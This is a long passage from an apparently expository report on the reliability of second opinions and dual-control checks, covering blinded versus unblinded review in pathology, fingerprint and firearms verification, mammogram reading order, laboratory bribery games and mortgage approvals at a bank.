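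The comparison between blinded and unblinded groups is weaker evidence than the trial because the researchers did not randomly assign pathologists to the groups. The blinded diagnoses came from 74 participants in an earlier study, and the unblinded second and third opinions came from 151 participants in a later one. The two groups had similar backgrounds. The confidence intervals are also consistent with a difference in accuracy of roughly three percentage points in either direction.

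Kerr and colleagues propose a blinded reading, followed by a discussion if the pathologists disagree. The main argument for unblinded reading is that it gives the second pathologist access to the first's observations, and this proposal keeps them available. Ruifeng Guo, a pathologist at the Mayo Clinic, told The Hospitalist that the first report can contain critical information and that restricting access to it carries risks. This objection to blinding is weaker if a laboratory passes on the clinical facts and withholds only the diagnosis, or withholds the whole report until the second pathologist has recorded an opinion.

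Some pathologists already view the slides before reading the first opinion. Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, told The Medical Republic that he and his colleagues look at the first opinion only after forming their own. Most participants in Kerr and colleagues' studies said that as consultants they read the first opinion after viewing the slides but before finalising their diagnosis. Neither study tested how much independence this habit preserves. A pathologist who has not written down a diagnosis can still shift towards the first opinion without noticing.

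### Fingerprint and firearms examiners

In fingerprint work, a second examiner often verifies the first examiner's conclusion. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six pairs of prints, each pairing a mark from an unknown person with a known print. The specialists worked under three conditions:

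- 16 received conclusions supposedly reached by an internationally recognised expert in a real case, with a copy of an official report
- 12 received conclusions attributed to an examiner described only as trained to competency
- 15 received the prints alone

Langenburg and colleagues report that the specialists who saw earlier conclusions gave fewer definitive answers and made fewer errors than those who saw none. The earlier conclusions made them more cautious, and especially reluctant to declare that two prints came from the same person.

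The researchers later repeated the experiment with 86 medical students. Like the dermatopathologists, the students tended to make mistakes when they saw an earlier conclusion, especially a wrong one. The students made 46 errors, and the specialists who saw earlier conclusions made 4. The larger number of students does not explain the difference. The specialists made errors in about 2% of their 168 comparisons, while the students' error rate would be about 9% even if their errors were spread across all 516 of their comparisons.

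Training may therefore protect people from adopting a colleague's mistake, but the dermatopathologists were highly trained too. A more likely reason for the difference is that fingerprint examiners can decline to reach a conclusion, whereas the dermatopathologists had to name a diagnosis. The examiners may also have been unusually wary, because a wrongful match in 2004 had drawn attention to the danger of repeating a colleague's error. The study used only six pairs of prints, so the result could also depend on which pairs the researchers chose.

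A verifier who cautiously answers "inconclusive" avoids confirming a false match but may also fail to confirm a true one.

A better-known result concerns information about the case rather than another examiner's verdict. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Some of those changes might have happened anyway, since *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* notes that examiners also change their decisions when nothing has biased them. For the same reason, Elmore and colleagues needed comparison cases with no earlier diagnosis.

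Firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case, seem to defer to one another more. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a European study of real casework in which the odds that a second examiner would disagree were five times as high when that examiner did not know the first verdict. For example, if examiners who knew the first verdict disagreed in 2% of cases, those who did not know it would disagree in about 9%. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. Similarly, Scottish mammogram readers agreed most with colleagues who had far more experience than they did.

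The paper calls unblinded verification "worse than ineffective" because it gives the impression that several examiners reached the same conclusion independently. It cites a proficiency test in which an examiner wrongly declared a match and the verifying colleague, who knew this conclusion, agreed without further discussion.

The casework study supports part of that criticism, because it shows that an unblinded verifier's agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. It does not show that unblinded verifiers catch nothing, since they still disagreed sometimes. Blinded second examiners disagreed more often, but they were not necessarily more accurate, because in some cases they may have been wrong. Researchers would need cases with known answers to measure accuracy, like the prints and slides in the other experiments.

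### Reading the batch in a different order

Two readers may also miss the same cancer because both are tired when they reach it. English readers normally read each batch in the same order, so any loss of attention would affect both of them on the same women, and blinding would not prevent this.

The English screening records discussed earlier come from a randomised trial of a possible remedy. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) covered 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. Just before a reader opened a batch, the software randomly assigned it to be read in the same order by both readers or in opposite orders. In half of the same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, so that a reader who found a batch reversed could not tell which group it was in.

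| | Opposite orders | Same order | Difference, percentage points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 | |
| Cancers found | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

Changing the order made no detectable difference. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a gain of one extra cancer per 2,000 women, which older records from eight centres had suggested was possible. The upper end of the confidence interval is one per 2,500, so a gain of one per 2,000 is unlikely.

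However, this comparison alone could easily have missed a moderate amount of fatigue. Suppose readers miss 15% of cancers in the first half of a batch and 25% in the second, and are otherwise independent. If they read in the same order, both miss 2.25% of the cancers in the first half and 6.25% in the second, or 4.25% on average. If they read in opposite orders, one is always fresh while the other is tired, so both miss 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75%. Even with fatigue this severe, opposite orders would catch only an extra 0.5% of cancers, or roughly one for every 20,000 women screened, and the trial was far too small to detect that difference.

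The first readers' results at different points in a batch are better evidence that fatigue is not a problem. HealthManagement (2016) quotes the researchers as finding no pattern of falling cancer detection as readers worked through a batch. Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that recalls did fall, for up to 60 cases, so readers seem to have raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers. If attention does not fade within a batch, the two readers have no shared fatigue that a different reading order could correct.

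Only 16 of the 46 centres had systems designed to hide the first verdict from the second reader. At the other centres, a second reader who reached a difficult case while still fresh might have copied the first reader's "normal", which would have made a real benefit of changing the order harder to see. Copying cannot explain the steady detection rate among first readers, because they had no earlier verdict to copy.

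The null result is weak evidence about the effects of longer periods of work. NIHR reports that readers went through as many as 26 batches in a day, and reversing the order within a batch does not make a reader less tired at the end of the day. The result also covers only cancers found at screening. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, included a later comparison of interval cancers over three years.

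Every woman in both groups of the trial had two readers, and the researchers randomised the order of the cases, not whether the second reader could see the first verdict. The trial is therefore not evidence against double reading or blinding, although a headline saying that two reading methods found equally many cancers could give that impression. No trial that randomised access to the first verdict has yet settled whether seeing it sways the second reader of a mammogram, so the strongest experimental evidence for that effect still comes from the skin biopsies.

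## Pathology audits and simulations of second opinions

When a patient moves to another hospital for treatment, the new hospital often asks for the original slides and has its own pathologist read them. An audit compares the two reports for every such patient over a year or two and counts the discrepancies. The count shows how often second opinions change a diagnosis in ordinary work, which the skin-biopsy trial could not. But the second pathologist usually has the first report, and the hospital normally treats the second diagnosis as the correct one.

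### How often a second hospital disagrees

*Mandatory second opinion surgical pathology at a large referral hospital* (1999) describes 6,171 cases that pathologists at Johns Hopkins Hospital re-read over 21 months. They changed 86 diagnoses, or 1.4%. The researchers counted a change only if it greatly altered the patient's treatment or prognosis, and excluded changes in a tumour's grade or stage. The rate was 9.5% for samples from the linings of the chest and abdomen, 5.1% for the female reproductive tract and 1.4% for the breast.

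*Breast pathology second review identifies clinically significant discrepancies* (Khazai, Middleton and colleagues, 2015) reported significant discrepancies in 226 of 1,970 breast cases (11.5%) at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, about eight times the Johns Hopkins rate. Much of the gap arises because Khazai and colleagues counted any disagreement that affected the patient's care, including disagreements about the hormone-receptor and other marker tests that guide drug treatment. Only 66 of the discrepancies concerned the type of lesion, but these made up 3.4% of all cases, still more than twice the Johns Hopkins rate.

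Johnson, Samulski and colleagues (2021) reviewed 740 patients whom eight affiliated hospitals had referred to the main cancer centre of an American health system. The diagnoses differed for 104 patients (14.1%), but this changed the care of only 30 (4.1%).

*Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (Dintzis, Raab and colleagues, 2026) tabulates many similar audits for a guideline on second review. In one, Soofi and colleagues re-read 502 breast needle biopsies and disagreed with the first diagnosis in 104. They classed 40 of these discrepancies as major because they could have affected care. Care changed for 15 of those 40 patients, and the researchers lost track of the other 25, so care changed for between 3% and 8% of all patients in the audit. Another audit covered 263 breast cases. Pathologists disagreed about 35% of them, but few patients' treatment changed.

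The highest rate in the table below comes from a melanoma clinic in Naples. *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists* (Ronchi, Pagliuca and colleagues, 2021) compared first and second opinions on 121 pigmented skin lesions and found discrepancies in 68.

| Cases re-read | Number | Any discrepancy | Serious discrepancy | What counted as serious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All organs, Johns Hopkins | 6,171 | – | 1.4% | Major change in treatment or prognosis, leaving out grade and stage |
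| Breast, MD Anderson | 1,970 | – | 11.5% | Affected care |
| Several organs, eight affiliated hospitals | 740 | 14.1% | 4.1% | Changed care |
| Breast needle biopsies | 502 | 20.7% | 8.0% | Could have affected care |
| Pigmented skin lesions, Naples | 121 | 56% | 34% | Different diagnostic category, or a difference in staging that affects treatment |

Dermatologists in the region sent patients to the Naples clinic after a diagnosis of melanoma, or when they still suspected melanoma despite a benign report. The cases were therefore far from a random sample, and a clinician had already doubted many of the benign diagnoses.

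The first pathologist's experience mattered too. In Naples, the second opinion changed the lesion's diagnostic category in 27 of 95 cases (28%) from centres that diagnosed fewer than 100 melanomas a year, and in 3 of 26 (12%) from larger centres. A referral hospital whose patients come mostly from small laboratories will find more discrepancies than one whose patients come from other specialist centres, even if its own pathologists are no better.

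### Why a discrepancy is not a proven error

A hospital that takes the second opinion as the truth can overestimate the first pathologist's error rate. Suppose two pathologists each misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 cases, their errors are independent, and only two diagnoses are possible. Both are wrong in 10 cases, only the first is wrong in 90, and only the second is wrong in another 90. If the second pathologist is blinded to the first diagnosis, the hospital finds 180 discrepancies and puts the first pathologist's error rate at 18%, when it is really 10%.

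Suppose the second pathologist sees the first diagnosis and adopts it in half of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The hospital finds 90 discrepancies and estimates the error rate at 9%, which is close to the true rate only by coincidence. The second pathologist has caught 45 of the first's errors instead of 90, so both are wrong in 55 cases instead of 10, and the audit cannot detect any of the 55.

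The second opinion deserves more trust when it comes from a specialist. If the second pathologist were blinded and misdiagnosed only 20 cases, the first would be wrong in 98 of the 116 discrepancies. Referral hospitals employ specialists, so most of the serious discrepancies in their audits are probably first-reader errors. The audits can't confirm this because they seldom have independent evidence of the correct diagnosis.

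The second pathologist may also have more to look at. In Naples, the laboratory cut at least two new sections from each tissue block, and often added deeper sections, special stains or genetic tests. The pathologists moved one woman's melanoma to a higher stage after examining several levels of the tissue and finding a microscopic ulcer. The first pathologist may not have had a slide that showed the ulcer. This benefits the patient, but the benefit comes from the extra tissue as much as from the second pathologist.

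The two Naples pathologists considered extra tests mandatory especially when they disagreed with each other or were inclined to depart significantly from the first diagnosis. This made their disagreements with the first diagnosis more reliable, but it also meant that when they agreed with a wrong one, they were less likely to run the tests that could have exposed the error. They agreed with each other in 115 of the 121 cases before any discussion, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since they worked in the same unit and both had access to the first report.

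A laboratory can repeat the test in some disputes. Khazai and colleagues report that repeat staining supported the second opinion in 20% of the discrepant marker results. Most disagreements about markers were over how to interpret the stain.

### Audits with blinded reviewers

Hiding the first diagnosis from the reviewer would remove one of these problems. *Blinded review as a method for quality improvement in surgical pathology* (Renshaw, Pinnar and colleagues, 2002) presented blinded review as a way for laboratories to check their own work. *Interpretation of skin biopsies by general pathologists* (Trotter and Bruecks, 2003) calls it an unbiased method of detecting errors. But blinded reviewers still make mistakes, and an audit will count those as discrepancies too.

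In a comparison published in PSQH, a patient safety publication, a blinded pathology review found more minor discrepancies than an earlier review, as one would expect from blinding, but fewer major ones. The blinded review, reported by Renshaw and colleagues in 2003, covered 5,000 biopsies within one department and found major discrepancies in 0.08% of cases and minor ones in 8.88%. The earlier review, from 1984, covered 3,000 surgical cases and found major discrepancies in 0.96% and minor ones in 2.2%. The comparison does not describe it as blinded.

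Other in-house reviews also found more major errors than Renshaw's. *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* reports eight major errors in 480 cases (1.7%) when pathologists reviewed earlier work. Renshaw's rate of 0.08% is based on only four cases with major errors, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

This comparison doesn't show that blinding hides major errors, because the departments differed in their staff and cases, the reviews were up to two decades apart, and each department may have drawn the line between "major" and "minor" differently. Reclassifying a few dozen disagreements would change a department's major rate several times over while barely affecting the total. The total was almost three times as high in the blinded review as in the 1984 one (9.0% against 3.2%), which is consistent with reviewers letting small differences pass when they see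 the first diagnosis. To test this properly, a laboratory would have to hide the first diagnosis for a random half of its own cases and settle every dispute in the same way.

### Simulated second opinions on breast biopsies

Simulations measure accuracy against a standard that does not depend on the second reader. Researchers ask many pathologists to diagnose the same slides independently, and a panel of experts agrees on a reference diagnosis for each slide. The researchers then use a computer to combine the recorded diagnoses as if the pathologists had consulted one another. All the readings are blinded, as in the earlier studies of pooled verdicts.

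*Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) simulated second opinions using 240 breast biopsies and 115 pathologists, who each read 60 cases. Three experienced breast pathologists set the reference diagnoses. The diagnostic categories were benign, atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), DCIS and invasive cancer.

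The simulation covered every possible ordered trio of pathologists for each case, more than 5 million in all. The third pathologist's diagnosis counted only when the first two disagreed. The final diagnosis was then the majority's or, if all three differed, the middle one, as in the earlier comparison of blinded and unblinded groups. The researchers then varied which cases received a second opinion and who gave it.

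| Cases that receive a second opinion | Final diagnosis differs from the panel's |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Only those first diagnosed as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Those for which the first pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required it | 19.2% |
| All | 18.1% |
| All, with only high-volume pathologists reading | 14.3% |

High-volume pathologists, who read at least 10 breast biopsies a week, misclassified 21.5% of cases when working alone, compared with 26.4% for the others. Their advantage over the average single reader therefore comes partly from experience, and second opinions lowered their rate from 21.5% to 14.3%.

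Reviewing only the invasive diagnoses had no statistically significant effect, because a single pathologist already classified 96% of invasive cancers correctly. Yet about two thirds of American laboratories have a second-review policy, and most of those policies require review of new invasive cancers. Elmore and colleagues do not recommend abandoning this review, since a mistaken diagnosis of invasive cancer can have severe consequences. But their results suggest that laboratories would correct more errors if they also reviewed atypia and DCIS. When all three diagnoses triggered a second opinion, the share of benign cases whose final diagnosis was too severe fell from 12.9% to 6.0%.

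A laboratory could also let pathologists decide when to get a second opinion. The participants wanted one on 35% of their readings, and they said that laboratory policy would not have required it for 71% of those. Their doubts were useful, since they made more errors on the cases they were unsure about. But second opinions also reduced errors on cases that the first pathologist considered straightforward, so a laboratory that relies on pathologists' doubts will miss some errors.

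### Skin lesions and the value of a specialist

Second opinions helped much less in a similar simulation of melanocytic lesions, the pigment-cell growths used in the randomised trial. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton and colleagues, 2019) combined the readings of 74 dermatopathologists and 113 general pathologists without that specialist training, each of whom had diagnosed 48 of 240 lesions. The simulation used the same five classes as the trial and the same rule for combining opinions as for the breast biopsies.

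| First pathologist | Second pathologist | Third pathologist, if needed | Misclassified by the first alone | Misclassified after second opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Any | Any | 47.9% | 44.8% |
| General | General | General | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| General | General | Dermatopathologist | 52.8% | 46.0% |
| General | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 52.8% | 40.7% |
| Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | Dermatopathologist | 40.5% | 36.7% |

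A general pathologist with second opinions from up to two dermatopathologists did no better than one dermatopathologist working alone (40.7% and 40.5%). For these lesions, a laboratory could get the same accuracy with fewer readings by sending the slides straight to a specialist. General pathologists' accuracy improved little when the second opinions came from other general pathologists.

The specialists' advantage may be somewhat exaggerated. The three panel members who set the reference diagnoses were experts in melanocytic lesions, and dermatopathologists may have agreed with them partly because they had learned the same conventions.

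Restricting second opinions to suspected melanomas did not reduce misclassification. Piepkorn and colleagues tested three versions of this policy, requiring a second opinion only when the first diagnosis was a thicker invasive melanoma, any invasive melanoma, or any melanoma including the earliest form, melanoma in situ. Overall misclassification was between 48.0% and 48.5%, compared with 47.9% for a single reader.

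A second opinion triggered only by a severe diagnosis can correct a diagnosis that is too severe, but it cannot catch a melanoma that the first pathologist diagnosed as something milder. It can also replace a correct diagnosis with one that is too mild. When only diagnoses of thicker invasive melanoma triggered a second opinion, the share of these melanomas whose final diagnosis was too mild rose from 27.9% to 33.6%.

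Laboratory policies nevertheless require second opinions more often for severe diagnoses. The participants said that policy would require one for 47.8% of their diagnoses in the most severe class, compared with 10.5% in the mildest.

### Why more readers do not settle some diagnoses

Second opinions made the least difference in the classes where pathologists needed them most.

| Panel's diagnosis of the skin lesion | Misclassified by one pathologist | Misclassified with second opinions on all cases |
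|---|---|---|
| Benign or mildly abnormal mole | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Moderately abnormal mole | 75.3% | 73.0% |
| Severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| Thin invasive melanoma | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 27.9% | 26.0% |

Atypia was similarly hard to classify in the breast biopsies. A single pathologist misclassified 52.2% of atypia cases, and the rate stayed above 34% under every strategy. The first two pathologists disagreed on 55.9% of these cases, compared with 3.7% of invasive cancers.

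Piepkorn and colleagues trace the problem to how pathologists make these diagnoses. The features pathologists judge, such as a lesion's size, symmetry and the abnormality of its cell nuclei, vary more or less continuously. Nothing in the tissue marks the point where a moderately abnormal mole becomes severely abnormal, so each pathologist has to choose a cut-off.

A hypothetical example shows why adding readers may not help. Suppose lesions range in severity from 0 to 100 and the expert panel puts everything above 50 in the higher class. Other pathologists' cut-offs follow a bell curve centred on 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The panel would put a lesion with a severity of 55 in the higher class, but only 31% of the other pathologists would. A majority of three would do so 23% of the time, and a majority of a large group almost never would.

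For a lesion with a severity of 65, by contrast, 69% of single pathologists and 77% of majorities would agree with the panel. Combining opinions cancels out the variation in individual cut-offs, but the group's cut-off is still 60. This is the situation from the difficulty model in which most readers get a case wrong and a larger majority vote makes the result worse.

For skin lesions, second opinions on all cases cut the share of diagnoses that were too severe from 6.3% to 3.1% but left the share that were too mild at about 42%. For moderately abnormal moles, the share of diagnoses that were too mild rose from 62.8% to 65.8%. Most pathologists evidently required more abnormality than the panel did before choosing a higher class.

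The panel may have been wrong about some of these lesions. Elmore and colleagues point out that doctors cannot check a diagnosis by waiting to see how the lesion behaves, because removing and treating it changes the outcome. Where the classes have no natural boundary, some of the misclassifications counted in the simulations may reflect a difference in convention between the panel and other pathologists. Such a difference can still harm a patient, because the class determines how much skin a surgeon removes and whether further treatment follows.

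Agreement between pathologists is a useful measure because it does not depend on the panel. Two single pathologists chose the same class for 54.8% of skin lesions, while two complete second-opinion processes, each with its own pathologists, reached the same result for 64.3%. For breast biopsies, agreement was 70.4% between single pathologists and 79.3% between second-opinion processes. Even with a second opinion on every case, a different set of pathologists would have given a different final diagnosis for more than a third of the skin lesions and about a fifth of the breast biopsies.

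These figures make ordinary practice look worse than it is, because both research groups deliberately chose many difficult cases. Piepkorn and colleagues cite an estimate that about 15% of melanocytic biopsies fall in the unreliable range. The pathologists also had only one slide per case and could not discuss it, whereas a real consultation can involve more tissue and an explanation of why the first pathologist was unsure. For the difficult lesions, Piepkorn and colleagues propose better diagnostic technology and fewer classes. Merging two classes removes a source of disagreement, which makes sense if the distinction doesn't affect treatment.

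### Who pays for the second opinion

Second opinions take time that hospitals do not always recover. *Prospective peer review in surgical pathology* describes an in-house scheme in which reviewing diagnostic biopsies before the reports went out took an average of 4 hours a day. The researchers considered the gain in accuracy worth the time.

Johnson and colleagues examined what their cancer centre earned from re-reading referred patients' slides. American insurers pay for a consultation on another hospital's slides under different billing codes from those for an original diagnosis. They found that the centre received 65.6% of what it would have earned for making the original diagnoses in the same cases. The shortfall was a particular concern for gynaecological, breast and chest cases, which were numerous and relatively poorly paid.

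By these figures, the centre reviewed about 25 patients for each one whose care changed. At the lower rate, 25 reviews cost payers about as much as 16 original diagnoses. The comparison of billing codes does not measure what the changes in care were worth, so it cannot show whether the reviews are good value. A single avoided operation could pay for many reviews, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that the changes may save money overall. But the savings would go largely to patients and insurers, while the hospital does the extra work for a reduced fee.

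### The American guideline on second review

The College of American Pathologists' *Interpretive Diagnostic Error Reduction* (2026) updates a 2016 guideline. It makes two strong recommendations: pathologists should develop procedures for reviewing cases, and carry out the reviews in time to benefit the patient. The panel rates the evidence for both as moderately certain. Under the guideline, laboratories should choose procedures that suit their work, document them and monitor the results, but it does not prescribe which cases need a second reader.

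The guideline also addresses unreliable categories. If reviews show poor agreement in an area, pathologists should work to improve it, for example by discussing difficult cases or practising on a shared set of slides. If they disagree about grades, they should use published criteria, which often have fewer levels and focus on the distinctions that matter for treatment.

The guideline is based largely on audits. Dintzis and colleagues list 52 studies in support of the first recommendation, 40 of them retrospective and none a randomised trial. Most measured agreement or discrepancies. These studies are good evidence that reviewers will find disagreements, but weaker evidence about how many of them are errors. The panel did no formal cost analysis.

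None of the guideline's six statements mentions blinding. The College's teaching slides describe the ideal second reader as an "independent reviewer" with at least as much expertise as the first, who reads the case before the diagnosis becomes final. They do not explain whether "independent" means unaware of the first diagnosis. The questions that guided the evidence review compared targeted review with random, usual or no review, but not blinded with unblinded reviewers. The randomised trial of earlier diagnoses is not among the studies the panel assessed, although it appeared in 2022 and the literature search ran until October 2024.

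Practice appears to vary. Piepkorn and colleagues write that a consultant usually knows the first diagnosis, but Elmore and colleagues report that about half the breast pathologists in an earlier survey said they typically hid their diagnosis from the second reviewer. Both practices are compatible with the guideline.

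## Four-eyes controls in finance: laboratory games and loan records

Banks apply the four-eyes principle to loans as well as payments. For example, a loan officer who brings in a borrower may need a colleague's approval for a large loan. In 1997 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, advised bank licensing authorities to check for such controls, including "segregation of various functions, crosschecking, dual control of assets, double signatures". Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, quote this guidance and class the principle as preventive control, because the second person acts before the bank carries out the decision. Detective control comes later, for instance when a new loan officer takes over a colleague's borrowers and discovers which loans have gone bad.

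As with payments, the second employee nearly always sees the first one's decision. Unlike a radiologist, who gains nothing from missing a cancer, a bank employee may gain from a bad loan or a false payment. The control therefore has to work against people who want the wrong outcome and may try to win over the second employee. Economists have studied this in laboratory bribery games and in banks' loan records.

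### The bribery game

Abbink and colleagues introduced the standard game in 2002. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, used a version with three steps:

1. A client with 12 units of play money decides how much to offer an official. The experimenter triples the offer, on the assumption that money is worth more to a poorly paid official than to a wealthy firm.
2. The official accepts or rejects it. An official who rejects keeps only a third of the tripled amount, and the rest goes to the public.
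3. An official who has accepted decides whether to do the client a favour, which gives the client 16 units, costs the official 4 and costs the public 24. If the official takes the money and does nothing, the public loses only 4.

The "public" was four other participants in some sessions. In others it was the charity Doctors without Borders, whose donation shrank with each favour.

No court will enforce a corrupt deal, so a bribe works only if the client can trust the official. A purely selfish official would take the bribe and do nothing, and a client who foresaw this would offer nothing. Schikora's participants played ten rounds with the same partners, so officials had a reason to honor the deal, because a satisfied client might pay again.

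Schikora had 192 people play the game in four arrangements. When two officials decided together, they first voted separately. If they disagreed, they learned each other's votes and voted again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they couldn't agree after that, the honest option took effect, so each official had a veto.

| Arrangement | Average bribe offered | Corrupt deals completed, share of possible deals |
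|---|---|---|
| One client, one official | 3.18 | 25% |
| Two clients, two officials who decide separately | 3.16 | 25% |
| One client, two officials who decide together and each receive the full bribe | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two clients, two officials who decide together and split each bribe | 4.15 | 42% |

If each official had independently been willing to complete a quarter of the deals, both would have been willing in only about 6%. The actual figures were around seven times as high, and well above those for a single official. The increase was statistically significant, although the experiment had only 28 pairs of officials.

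### How a veto failed to stop the deals

Most of the officials who first objected to a deal gave way. When each official received the full bribe, the pair's first votes differed on 32% of possible deals, and 73% of those deals went through. When they split the bribe, their first votes differed on 39% of possible deals, and 53% of those went through. If every first objection had stood, the pairs would have completed 24% of deals with full bribes and 22% with split bribes, about the same as officials working alone.

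Persuasion is only part of the explanation, because by the same figures about 40% of pair members' first votes already favoured the corrupt deal, compared with 25% of single officials' decisions. The pairs were offered somewhat larger bribes, and they may have learned from earlier rounds that cooperation was profitable.

The messages suggest that the persuasion was more about future earnings than harm to others. Of the 132 statements Schikora sorted, 56% contained an argument about earning more in later rounds, while about 12% mentioned the harm to others. The pairs also played more shrewdly than single officials, refusing low bribes and rewarding high ones more often, which gives clients a reason to pay more. By Schikora's estimates, a bribe of 3 units succeeded 20% of the time with a single official and 17% with a pair who each received the full bribe. A bribe of 8 units succeeded 56% of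 the time with a single official and 72% with the pair.

How far this result applies outside the laboratory depends on whether clients have to pay bribes in advance, as they did in the game. Pairs did not differ significantly from single officials in how they responded when a bribe was first offered. They differed in the third step, when officials who had taken the money decided whether to deliver, and pairs were more reliable. That reliability matters a great deal to a client who has to pay in advance, but a client who can pay on delivery doesn't need it.

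Both officials also received the same reward from the deal. A bank has a similar arrangement when the employee who approves a transaction is on the same bonus scheme as the colleague who proposed it.

### Does it matter whether the two can talk?

Other experiments disagree about whether a second person makes bribery more common. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018) describes an experiment in China and Germany in which groups of three made the decisions on both sides and could talk to each other. The four-eyes principle again did not reduce corruption.

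Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, added the second person on the briber's side. Two potential bribers, who could not communicate, both had to agree before any money went to the official. Adding the second briber had no effect when they played once, but it reduced bribes when they played repeatedly.

In another laboratory game, adding a second official significantly reduced corruption by making the outcome more uncertain. When the researchers added an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept, the reduction disappeared entirely.

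Horten noticed that corruption had risen or stayed the same where the partners could talk and had fallen where they could not, and ran an experiment to test this directly. The 177 participants, mostly students at the University of Passau, played in groups of one firm and two officials. The firm could offer a bribe, which benefited all three only if both officials accepted. The groups changed after each of five rounds. In half of the conditions, the two officials could chat for 30 seconds before deciding.

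| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that offered a bribe | 67% | 54% |
| Officials who accepted an offer | 50% | 52% |
| Offers that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Offers on which both made the same decision | 50% | 79% |
| Bribes completed, share of all possible bribes | 17% | 22% |

Chatting barely changed how willing individual officials were to take a bribe, but it made them more likely to accept the same offers. Without chat, 25% of offers were accepted by both officials, exactly what we would expect if each independently accepted half. With chat, both accepted 41% of offers, compared with the 27% expected if they had decided independently. This implies a correlation of just under 0.6 between their decisions. The same arithmetic applies to two mammogram readers who miss the same cancers, except that the officials could agree to take the bribe together.

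In mostly short messages, officials said what they would do or asked what the other intended, and few mentioned honesty or harm. The groups changed every round, so these pairs had no shared history, but half a minute was enough for them to coordinate. Regularly assigning a new approver would therefore not prevent this kind of cooperation if the two people can talk first.

The experiment has serious weaknesses. It was a student seminar project with no money for payouts, so participants received snacks and the "harm to society" was a sheet of paper the experimenter tore up. Horten also concludes that communication significantly increased corruption as a share of all possible bribes, but reports no test for the rise from 17% to 22%. The rise is not statistically significant on a standard test (p-value of about 0.24), because firms offered fewer bribes when the officials could chat.

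Even taken at face value, Horten's result explains only part of the conflict between the experiments. Officials in this game accepted about half of the offers. If a single official would do the same, requiring a second cuts the success rate from 50% to 25% when the two cannot talk, and to 41% when they can. Talking removes most of the benefit of the second person, but two people still do better than one. Schikora found that two did worse, which probably also required a long relationship with a client who paid in advance.

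Silence alone is not enough to make the control work, since the two bribers in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's one-shot game could not talk and bribed no less. Uncertainty seems to matter more than silence. This would also explain the effect of the intermediary, who reduced the uncertainty without the two officials talking to each other.

### A second approval for risky mortgages

Banks can reduce the temptation to cooperate by giving the second person different interests. Economists have disagreed about whether this helps. One theory likens the two employees to a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, who together bring out more relevant facts than one neutral person would. Another predicts that people will work less hard once they feel controlled. A third view is that a statistical model will judge borrowers better than any expert, so a second expert can only make decisions worse.

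Berg's *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (2015) examined 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank where loan officers and risk managers had opposing interests. It found that involving a risk manager reduced the default rate by more than half. According to the 2014 working version, loan officers had incentives to lend as much as possible, while risk managers received a fixed salary and faced blame from colleagues if too many borrowers defaulted.

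The loan officer entered the borrower's details, and software calculated a rating, starting at 1 for the safest, and the loan's size as a share of the home's value. The loan officer could approve safe applications alone. For riskier ones, a risk manager in a central office, who never spoke to the borrower, reviewed the file and made the final decision.

Riskier borrowers default more often, so simply comparing loans with and without a second approval would mislead. A change in the bank's rules made a better comparison possible. Until April 2009, only loans larger than the home's value needed a second approval. From May 2009, the bank also required one for borrowers with ratings of 6 to 8 who wanted to borrow between 90% and 100% of the home's value, and for those with a rating of 8 who wanted more than 72%. The table shows the share of loans between 90% and 100% of the home's value that defaulted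 within two years.

| Borrower's rating | Defaults, February 2008 to April 2009 | Defaults, May 2009 to September 2011 | Second approval from May 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 5.3% | 3.4% | No |
| 5 | 9.4% | 4.4% | No |
| 6 | 14.2% | 2.5% | Yes |
| 7 | 17.4% | 3.5% | Yes |
| 8 | 16.0% | 4.8% | Yes |

Defaults fell in every row as the economy improved, but they fell much more where risk managers had begun to review applications. After the reviews began, borrowers rated 6 defaulted less often than those with the better rating of 5. Using all the loans, Berg compared the change in defaults in the affected groups with the change in the others and found that the second approval cut the odds of default by 59%.

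Berg also compared borrowers just on either side of the threshold, using only the later period. If nothing else changed at the threshold, a sudden drop in defaults there must come from the second approval. The bank's staff confirmed to Berg that they did not use the same threshold for pricing or other decisions. The odds of default were 66% lower with the second approval, a fall of about 2.8 percentage points from the 4.4% default rate at a rating of 5.

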